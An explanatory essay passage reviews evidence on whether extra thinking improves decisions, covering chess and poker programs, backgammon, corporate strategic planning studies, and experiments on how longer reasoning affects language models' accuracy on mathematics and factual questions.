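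Weaker players gained the most in the second position, since stronger ones found good moves even in the fastest games. The players chose which kind of game to enter, so those in slow games may have differed in other ways from those in fast ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment with a simpler game, four-in-a-row, in which the researchers set the time limits. People with longer limits planned further ahead but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

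### Do players think where it pays?

If thinking helps only in some positions, a good player should save time for those. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether players do this, using 12.49 million Lichess games. For each position, they compared the move an engine chose after a deep search with the one it chose after the shallowest possible search, and took the difference in the chance of winning as the benefit of thinking.

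Players took longer on moves where thinking helped more, and stronger players adjusted their time more. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. However, the correlation was weak, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within a player's game. Players also thought longer when a deeper search looked as if it might change their choice, even if it turned out not to. They could hardly avoid this, because they had to decide whether to think before they knew what they would find.

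Players spend some of this time on choices that barely matter. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that good blitz players thought longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the second best. Under the stopping rule described earlier, a player who knew the moves were that close should pick either one immediately. But the player has to calculate to find out, because two moves that look equally good may differ greatly in strength.

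### Poker: a better strategy over hidden cards

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, but a simplified last round of betting shows how much thinking can still help. The pot holds 100 chips. The first player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and may bet 100 chips. The second player has a hand that beats only the worthless one, and must call or fold if the first player bets.

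If the second player always folds, a good opponent will bet every time and take every pot. If the second player always calls, the opponent will stop bluffing, and the second player will win 100 chips half the time and lose 100 the other half. Both plans average zero. The best plan is to call half the time at random, which guarantees an average of 25 chips whether or not the opponent bluffs. The opponent's best reply is to bluff with half the worthless hands, so one bet in three is a bluff.

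Careful reasoning is therefore worth 25 chips a hand to the second player. Seeing the opponent's card would be worth another 25, because the opponent could no longer bluff and the second player would win half of all the pots. Reasoning can't provide those extra chips, because when the opponent bets, the second player already knows that the chance of a bluff is one in three, and more thought won't change that.

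Libratus and Pluribus, two programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, do this kind of reasoning for full games of no-limit Texas hold'em. Each first played against itself to work out a rough strategy for the whole game. During a hand, it searched for a more precise strategy for the rest of that hand. The search assigned probabilities to all the hands an opponent might hold, given the bets so far, and worked out how the program should play every hand it might hold itself. The program had to plan for all its possible hands because betting big only with strong cards would give them away. The search could make better use of the clues in an opponent's bets, but it could not reveal the opponent's cards.

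In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals, one opponent at a time. It won an average of nearly $15 a hand, or 147 thousandths of the big blind, a compulsory bet that was $100 in that match. Its predecessor, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015 by about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Besides the change in search, Libratus also used far more computing power in preparation. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus, playing at tables with five professionals, had won by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

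Brown said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The figure must be an extrapolation, since he also said that three years of work had enlarged the models only a hundredfold. It may be far too high, but the extra thinking time still greatly improved these programs, even though much of the relevant information stayed hidden.

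None of this made single hands predictable. Libratus had an advantage from the first hand, but its results could not have shown this reliably until much later. If results in a match like this one vary from hand to hand with a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, which is plausible for this form of poker, a player with Libratus's advantage has only a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 63% after 1,000, and over 99.9% after 120,000.

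### Backgammon: better moves, same dice

Backgammon players can see the whole board, but dice decide which moves they may make. A program can't calculate the next roll, so it considers all 21 different rolls and weights them by probability. It can also play out each possible move many times with random dice and choose the one with the best average result. Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin tried this in 1996 with programs of very different strengths and cut the programs' error rates, in some cases by a factor of five or more. One simple program lost about half a point a game to TD-Gammon, one of the strongest players of its time. With a few seconds of simulation before each move, it played almost as well as TD-Gammon.

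The dice still give weak players a good chance in a short match. The First Internet Backgammon Server, an early site for online play, uses a rating formula that accounts for match length. The best programs are rated roughly 500 points above a newcomer's starting rating. For a gap of that size, the formula gives the stronger player a 64% chance of winning a match to one point and a 95% chance in a match to 25 points. In chess, a 500-point gap gives an expected score of 95% in a single game, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

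The end of a backgammon game shows how thinking can improve a decision without predicting the outcome. A player has two pieces left, on the points numbered 6 and 2, and still has to move one of them a single step. The opponent is certain to finish next turn, so the player must remove both pieces with the next roll. Moving the piece on 2 leaves pieces on 6 and 1, and 15 of the 36 possible rolls then win. Moving the piece on 6 leaves pieces on 5 and 2, and 19 rolls win. By counting these rolls for a minute, the player can raise the chance of winning from 42% to 53%.

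A forecaster watching the game gains nothing from this. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.243 after the worse move and 0.249 after the better one. The better move brings the player's chances closer to even, which makes the outcome slightly harder to predict. Someone comparing the two moves by their results alone, without counting the rolls, would need to watch about 310 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

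## Does more planning help organisations when their surroundings are unpredictable?

A company launching a product may not know who its competitors will be, whereas a backgammon player knows the odds of every roll. The company also cannot replay the launch to learn whether another plan would have worked better, so management researchers compare companies instead. They ask whether companies that plan more thoroughly perform better, and whether the answer changes when markets are unstable.

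Many studies of planning in organisations measure comprehensiveness, which is how extensively a firm's top executives gather and analyse information before a major decision. A comprehensive firm consults people with many kinds of expertise, considers several alternatives and studies the costs and benefits of each. The measure combines deliberation with the search for evidence, so even a clear result would not show which of the two had helped.

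### Paint makers and sawmills

James Fredrickson published two of the first direct tests in 1984. One covered 38 firms that made paint and coatings, a stable industry, and the other, with Terence Mitchell, covered 27 sawmill firms in an unstable one. *An exploratory approach to measuring perceptions of strategic decision process constructs* (Fredrickson, 1986) describes how the studies measured comprehensiveness, using structured interviews and a written scenario. The scenario showed a firm facing a major problem and the steps it took to reach a decision, and executives indicated how their own firms would have acted. Everyone in an industry responded to the same decision, but the answers show what executives thought their firms would do, which may differ from what the firms did.

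Paint makers that made decisions more comprehensively performed better, while sawmills that did so performed worse. Fredrickson and Iaquinto (1989), in *Inertia and Creeping Rationality in Strategic Decision Processes*, repeated the original studies' questionnaires in 1986 with 45 firms in the two industries and found that both relationships had held since those studies.

The follow-up makes it less likely that the first results were a fluke of one period. But firms had changed their habits only modestly, so it largely re-examined the same companies. The samples were also small. With 27 firms, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.38 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. With only one stable and one unstable industry, any other difference between paint makers and sawmills could explain the contrast.

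### Why later studies disagreed

In a changing market, executives' experience goes out of date, so they may have more to gain from fresh analysis. But the analysis takes time and money, and the market may change again before they finish. In a dissertation on strategic decisions, Shepherd (2010) recounts Henry Mintzberg's argument that formal planning "works best when it extrapolates the present". Igor Ansoff, a defender of planning, replied that Mintzberg had drawn sweeping conclusions from a single case. Shepherd also cites a study by Khatri and Ng (2000), which found that reliance on intuition went with better performance in an unstable environment and worse performance in a stable one, which fits Fredrickson's pattern.

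Other results conflict with these. James Dean and Mark Sharfman (1996) followed decisions at manufacturers of products such as steel, footwear and paint, and found that more comprehensive processes led to more effective decisions whether or not the environment was stable. *Environmental attributes, strategy-making comprehensiveness and firm performance* (1990), a dissertation on computer companies, found that firms did better when they matched the comprehensiveness of their planning to their surroundings. Chanda and Ray (2025), in *Is comprehensiveness in making strategic decisions always helpful?*, still described the research as giving "incongruous answers".

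Forbes (2007) argues in *Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness* that part of the trouble is that the studies measured different things. Most theories were about the quality of decisions, but most studies measured firms' performance. A firm can make a good decision and still lose money because a regulator limits its prices. Performance can also affect planning instead of the other way round.

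Forbes also objects to treating all unstable environments alike, because they differ in how much information is available to a firm and how clear its meaning is. Executives in an industry of large, publicly traded companies can read their competitors' annual reports and analysts' assessments. The founder of a start-up in a new industry may struggle even to identify the competitors. Film studios have plenty of figures on past films but can explain the successes in several contradictory ways. Forbes expects comprehensiveness to improve decisions only when information is plentiful and clear.

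The film example illustrates Young's point that more evidence helps only if it comes from the right place. Suppose a studio has always released its films with famous actors in the summer and its other films in the autumn. If the summer films earned more, the actors or the season could be responsible. A hundred more releases on the same pattern would not show which, however carefully the studio analysed them. A few films with famous actors released in the autumn would begin to answer the question, but the studio may have to change its own release schedule to get that evidence.

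Forbes does not claim that past findings confirm the proposal. The manufacturers that Dean and Sharfman studied were probably in industries with plentiful, clear information. The meaning of the information may have been less clear in an experiment by Jill Hough and Margaret White (2003), where comprehensiveness did not improve decisions in an unstable setting. But Forbes inferred what the information was like in both studies after the results were known. A proper test would rate the information in each industry before measuring the decisions.

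A further explanation is that researchers have confused thoroughness with slowness. Ismail and Zhao (2017), in *Comprehensiveness in Strategic Decision Making*, point out that one older scale included the time managers spent analysing key decisions, and another included how quickly they chose among alternatives. They would also separate formal procedures, such as sequential reviews and written reports, from informal but wide-ranging analysis. They expect formal procedures to do more harm in fast-changing markets because such procedures cause delay.

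### Fast decisions at eight computer firms

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) provides the best-known evidence that thorough decisions can be quick. In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt's research group interviewed the top executives of eight microcomputer firms, while new technology and IBM's arrival were transforming the industry. They reconstructed one or two major decisions at each firm, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance, and timed each from the first deliberate step, such as arranging a meeting, to the commitment to act.

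| | Four fast firms | Four slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken for each decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Alternatives considered for each decision | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Regular operations meetings per week | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |

Eisenhardt reports that the fast firms took an average of 2.8 months to decide and the slow ones 14, although the ten decisions listed in the paper average 2.4 and 12 months. The slow firms took about five times as long on either set of figures.

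The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, but it was mostly current information about their own operations and competitors. They tracked orders, cash, stock and engineering progress every day or week. The slow teams paid less attention to such figures, and some relied more on forecasts. Executives at one slow firm, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. They took a year to decide that they needed a new strategy and another six months to choose one. Triumph, a fast firm, chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and revised its budget in six weeks.

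The fast teams also compared several options at once. When Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several potential partners while exploring bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, and when that failed it took another five months to find a replacement. Comparing options can save time because their strengths and weaknesses are easier to see side by side, and because a team with a second choice does not have to start again.

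Among these firms, the slow teams sometimes made the most careless choices. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for much of a year, met opposition from the whole team, and then made a snap decision to develop a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. The fast teams delayed fewer decisions to wait for evidence that might never come. An Omicron executive said, "You don't know any more even though you wait." The fast teams could also deliberate briefly because they had already done much of the searching.

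Eisenhardt links speed to success but calls the evidence tenuous. Sales were rising at all four fast firms, and by the following year three had gone public or announced plans to. Among the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt, Presidential lost 30% of its sales and Alpha's sales stagnated. Omicron recovered under a new chief executive who made decisions faster but also made other changes. Success may itself make executives quicker and more confident, and executives at a failing firm may remember its decisions as slower than they were.

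Eisenhardt also used the same eight cases both to find patterns and to support them. If four of eight firms succeed, a trait shared by four firms but unrelated to success has a 1-in-70 chance of matching the successful ones exactly. A researcher who examines 30 unrelated traits has about a 35% chance of finding at least one such match. The study is good evidence that fast decisions can be thorough, because a few clear cases are enough to show that, but it's much weaker evidence that speed makes firms succeed.

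### The average effect of formal planning

Pooling studies reduces the problem of small samples. In *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance* (1994), Chet Miller and Laura Cardinal combined 26 studies and found that firms that planned more tended to grow faster and earn higher profits. The average correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2, and even at 0.2, differences in planning could account for only about 4% of the variation in performance. They attributed most of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in research methods.

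In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (2019), Bert George, Richard Walker and Joost Monster reached a similar conclusion from 31 studies. They found a moderate positive relationship between planning and performance in both public and private organisations. It was strongest when researchers measured formal planning and when they judged performance by effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieved its goals. This may partly be because organisations with formal plans have written goals that they can report having met.

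The relationship also depends on a firm's age. In *Should Entrepreneurs Plan or Just Storm the Castle?*, Jan Brinckmann, Dietmar Grichnik and Diana Kapsa (2010) pooled 46 studies of small firms and found that planning was more strongly related to performance in established firms than in new ones. An established firm has sales and customer records to analyse, so the finding fits Forbes's argument that analysis needs enough information.

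None of these averages shows that planning causes success, because successful organisations can afford more planners. Suppose planning has no effect, but 60 of every 100 profitable firms have a planning department and only 40 of every 100 unprofitable ones do. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between planning and profitability will be 0.2, as large as the averages in the reviews. Fredrickson and Iaquinto found some support for this concern. As firms grew and their executive teams stayed together longer, their decisions became more comprehensive, which the researchers called "creeping rationality".

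When executives rate both their planning and their results, the ratings can also correlate because confident people rate both highly. Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021), in *Method in the madness?*, combined studies of comprehensiveness and concluded that its positive relationship with firms' results probably came from such subjective measures. Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, reanalysed the evidence and disagreed. They also argued that the time between a decision and the measurement of its results matters more than Samba and colleagues had allowed. Even if Miller and McKee are right about the ratings, better measurement alone cannot show whether planning improved results or good results gave firms the money to plan.

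### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who receives the training. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Arnaldo Camuffo, Alessandro Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports one with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their ideas were feasible. The researchers also taught half of them to reason like scientists by explaining why their idea should work, turning the explanation into hypotheses that could prove false, and testing those hypotheses rigorously. The others followed their own intuitions about how to assess their ideas.

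Over about a year, the founders with the scientific training earned more revenue and were more likely to pivot to a substantially different idea, but were no more likely to give up. Revenue is a noisy measure at this stage, because many start-ups have not sold anything after a year and a few successful firms can determine a group's average.

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making: Large-Scale Replication and Extension*, Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues (2024) combined the original trial with three more, covering 759 firms in total. Across the four trials, the training did make founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Its effect on pivots was less simple than in the original trial. Trained founders were more likely to change direction a few times, and less likely to stick to their first idea or change direction many times.

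Abandoning an idea that would have failed anyway can be a good result, because the founder loses less time and money. But a founder can also give up too soon, and nobody observes how an abandoned business would have done, so the number of closures alone isn't enough to judge whether decisions improved.

The trials changed both how founders thought and how they collected evidence. But both groups learned how to get feedback from the market, so the benefit probably came from choosing better tests and interpreting the results better, not simply from being told to look for evidence.

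A founder who wants to sell meal kits might start with a 30% chance of having a viable idea. Asking friends whether they like it is a poor test, because they would be encouraging 90% of the time if the idea were viable and 85% if it were not. Their encouragement would raise the probability only to 31%. Asking strangers to pay in advance is more informative. If 80% of viable ideas would pass that test and only 10% of the others would, passing raises the probability to 77% and failing lowers it to 9%. The founder needs to think to choose the second test, but learns about the market only by running it.

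Researchers could separate the effects of theory and testing more cleanly by teaching some founders only to develop explicit theories, others only to run rigorous tests, and a third group to do both. The existing trials show only that training in how to reason about evidence changed what founders did when they could collect new evidence quickly and cheaply, not that planning works in general. A company deciding whether to build a factory has fewer chances to test its assumptions.

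### Planning without a reliable forecast

When planners cannot predict the future or test the important assumptions in time, they can look for choices that would work in many futures. In scenario planning, a team describes several plausible futures in detail and considers how the organisation would cope with each. Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973.

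Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which uses computer models to test a proposed plan against many possible futures. Analysts simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to cope better with those conditions and run the simulations again. They can start without everyone agreeing on how likely each future is.

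For example, planning can help a town choose a water treatment plant when it doesn't know whether demand will grow. The town can build a small plant, a large one, or a small one with land and pipes reserved for expansion. The table gives the total cost of each in millions of dollars, including emergency supplies or a later expansion if demand is high.

| Choice | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Largest regret |
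|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Large plant | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Expandable plant | 25 | 70 | 10 |

Regret is how much more a choice costs than the cheapest choice for the future that arrives. If demand stays low, the large plant costs 40 more than the small one. The expandable plant is never the cheapest in hindsight, but its regret is at most 10.

The town still has to estimate the chance of high demand, but only roughly. The expandable plant costs least on average if that chance is between 20% and about 78%, so two experts who put it at 30% and 70% can agree on what to build. If the chance is only 5%, the small plant is cheaper on average, and reserving land for expansion isn't worth the money. The expandable plant also saves money only if the town notices rising demand in time to expand, so its advantage depends on using information that arrives later.

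Robert Lempert and David Groves (2010) applied the method to a water agency in Southern California, in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change*. They identified combinations of lower rainfall, reduced groundwater and smaller imports that would make the agency's existing plan costly, and compared ways of adapting it. Such a study can show that a revised plan performs better in the simulated futures, but it can't protect the agency from a problem the model leaves out.

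The benefits of these methods are much less well documented than their procedures. The evidence for robust decision making consists mainly of case studies and simulations, and it often takes decades to learn whether a plan was right. Researchers have tested scenario planning more directly, but usually by measuring its effects on judgement. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found in an experiment that it made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded. But Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that experts who imagined many scenarios in detail came to think too many of them likely, and gave probabilities for competing outcomes that added up to more than 100%. Shell's success is memorable, but a fair test would also count the companies that wrote careful scenarios and gained nothing from them.

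## Do language models answer better when they reason longer without new evidence?

Researchers can isolate the effect of extra reasoning in a language model, which they can't do with a company's decision. They keep the model and the question the same, cut off outside sources and change only the amount of reasoning.

Studies vary how much a model reasons by using the methods described in the first section: effort settings, thinking budgets, budget forcing (adding "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop) and parallel attempts. Some models have to answer when they reach their budget, even if they have not finished reasoning. With parallel attempts, a vote usually selects the most common answer.

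*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that "test-time scaling" covers several distinct methods. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) even includes tool use, which can bring in new evidence.

### Mathematics and code

Longer reasoning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where the question usually contains everything the answer depends on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. On FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks that a model carries out by typing commands) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields), scores kept rising well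 beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually did better with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. However, the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

Some of these gains did not come from deliberation. On the mathematics and programming tasks, the models could run code, which is close to reasoning when the code only calculates something the question already determines. But in one version of the test, the models also received new evidence, because they could submit up to 999 answers and the software reported whether each was correct. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

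### Factual questions without a search tool

Between June 2025 and March 2026, Zhao and colleagues asked 14 reasoning models factual questions that require little calculation, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. The models had no search or other tools. The researchers sampled 800 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble what people type into search engines. They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which often require a model to combine facts, such as naming the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Another language model marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its marks differed from human ones in 2 of 300 sampled cases.

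More reasoning rarely led to more correct answers. When o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 percentage points from nearly three times as much reasoning. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, but they gained nothing more at high effort.

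Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors came from questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so the extra reasoning mainly made it more likely to guess. Grok-3 mini's error rate fell by 4.4 points, but in 93.1% of the cases where an error disappeared, the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

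Zhao and colleagues also describe something like confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. As further evidence, they report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared later, after about three times as many tokens.

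The clearest gains in accuracy came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started with very small reasoning budgets. Raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved both models' accuracy on SimpleQA by over 6 points, but doubling the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain. With 256 tokens, the models often ran out before they finished reasoning. Flash also gave more wrong answers with larger budgets, because finishing its reasoning led it to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined.

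### The first few hundred tokens

These results compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Switching reasoning on at all can make a much larger difference, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared models without reasoning and with a modest amount, about 200 to 1,000 tokens on average.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | FRAMES accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
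|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

Part of GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES came from answering more questions, since it declined 75% of them without reasoning. But it was also right more often when it did answer, in 81% of attempts with reasoning compared with 58% without.

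It is less obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a single fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that the model does more computation as it processes more text. To test this, they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The sentence has no useful content, so the gain apparently came from the extra computation. On the same questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of repetition, then shrank.

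The rest of the gain came mostly from recalling related facts, as someone might remember a colleague's name by picturing the office where they worked. Recalling related facts can also mislead a model, because answers were more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact.

These gains are consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the facts were already stored in the model. The gains also seem to disappear when a model has stored too little of the relevant information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average improvement of 2.3 points, with none on the hardest tier of facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0, largely because it declined more questions.

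### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues then tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which combine several obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that someone with the same name as the winner of an architecture medal wrote a 2023 article about it. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

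This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini could not make up for the missing documents by reasoning. The gain with search came from both gathering evidence and reasoning about it. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving the model a fixed set of documents and varying only its reasoning effort.

*MemoReason* (2026) comes close to this design, with questions that test reasoning from a given context. On its factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 90.75% at low reasoning effort to 94.25% at medium, then fell to 92.67% at high.

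### Why longer reasoning can make answers worse

Missing facts can explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why it falls. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to study such falls. In one set of questions, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, or a similar pair, and must say how many items there are. The answer is always two, but the questions include up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length, because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers.

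In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of other students' habits and grades largely corrected this shift.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions. But that comparison ranked five answers to each question by how long the model had chosen to reason, and the model may reason for longer when it is trying to recover from an early mistake. The fall did not appear when the researchers set the length themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on this task fell under both methods, which is stronger evidence that longer reasoning does harm. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not represent ordinary use, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic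 tests.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, attribute the falls in accuracy to growing variation in a model's answers. They used budget forcing on three small models derived from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on school and competition mathematics. On the school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000. Its answers to the same question also became far more varied as it reasoned longer.

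Their explanation imagines answers scattered along a line. The centre of the scatter is a distance d from the correct answer, and answers closer to the correct one earn more reward. If s² is the variance of the answers and w² the variance of the reward curve, the expected reward is proportional to:

exp(−d² / (2(s² + w²))) / √(s² + w²)

With d = 3 and w = 1, this is 0.01 with no scatter. It rises to 0.20 when s² is 8, because some answers now land near the correct one, and falls to 0.10 when s² is 99, because most answers land far away. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer reasoning are largely an illusion. But they keep the centre of the answers fixed in their model, which means they assume that reasoning never moves it closer to the truth, and that is the point in dispute. Writing "Wait" each time a small model is about to finish also differs from training a model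 to use a long reasoning budget well.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue that longer reasoning can lead models to abandon correct answers. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, one of them a version of DeepSeek R1, on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. The researchers also read 80 cases in which a correct answer had become wrong, and judged that the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer in 54 of them.

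The 0.9 percentage point decline is too small to support much of an argument, because it equals about half of one problem out of 60. The counts of changed answers also conflict with the accuracy figures. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues count 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 solved problems, but the model had solved only about 33. Their examples show that models sometimes abandon correct answers, but the study does not reliably show how often.

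*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that reasoning helped the Qwen3 models answer some trivia questions they had missed, but also led them to change some answers that had been right.

### Several attempts instead of one long one

A long chain of reasoning builds on earlier steps, so one early mistake can affect everything after it. Separate attempts start afresh, and their mistakes may differ. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the school problems with a budget of about 16,000 tokens. Forcing the smallest model to keep reasoning lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points compared with its normal reasoning. Using the same number of tokens for separate attempts and taking a vote raised accuracy by 10.1 points over the same baseline.

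Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. A vote over 15 independent attempts is right 79% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 21% of the time, because the model's most common answer is usually wrong. But a right answer that appears 40% of the time will usually win if the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers.

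Checking answers can work better than taking a vote among them. If a programmer has a thorough set of tests, one working program among a hundred attempts is enough, because the programmer can use the tests to find it. Repeated tries in the simple model of Hex also helped only if the best attempt could be identified. A language model has no such test for someone's date of birth unless it can look the date up.

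The results on factual questions fit this reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues took votes over as many as 15 attempts, accuracy did not rise consistently for most of the five models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 times the computation. All five models gave fewer wrong answers, but mostly because they answered "I don't know" instead. On SimpleQA, this accounted for 73.9% of GPT-5 mini's reduction in errors. Voting usefully led the models to abstain more often when they did not know a fact, but it seldom supplied the correct answer.

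Asking a different model may not supply the missing facts either. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if it answered correctly in fewer than two of eight attempts. By this measure, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. In pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. With so many facts unknown, much of this overlap would occur by chance, but it was greater than chance in every pair.

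### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the evidence that longer reasoning fails to help or does harm comes from models released in 2025, including all 14 in the main study by Zhao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues published in 2026 but also used models from 2025. Later studies have tested some newer models, but none tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4.

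The November 2026 study by Aijaz and colleagues comes closest to a replication. Switching on reasoning in Gemma-4-12B raised the share of facts it reliably recalled from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. With gpt-oss-120B, raising the reasoning effort mainly lengthened the reasoning before a wrong answer. Some models also reasoned up to twice as long about facts they could not recall as about facts they could.

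Aijaz and colleagues also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Their definition of "unknown" almost guarantees a high figure, because a fact no longer counts as unknown once the model gets it right in two of eight attempts.

The evidence that longer reasoning causes more errors is less consistent. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond when they lack the relevant knowledge, found that reasoning models invented more than other models, but that a larger reasoning budget did not make this worse. gpt-oss-20b invented less at medium effort than at low, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that its errors rose sharply with effort. The two studies used different questions and prompts, which can both affect how readily a model says it doesn't know. *TRAPSBench* (2026) includes questions about videos that the videos cannot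 answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same there on knowing when to decline, whether its reasoning budget was normal or low.

Better training could correct some of these faults. A model can learn to ignore irrelevant numbers, stop once it has checked an answer, and reply "I don't know". In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the newer models gained from large budgets, which suggests that developers have already improved how models use time, at least in mathematics and programming. So the failures of 2025 are poor evidence about how much today's best models gain from reasoning longer.

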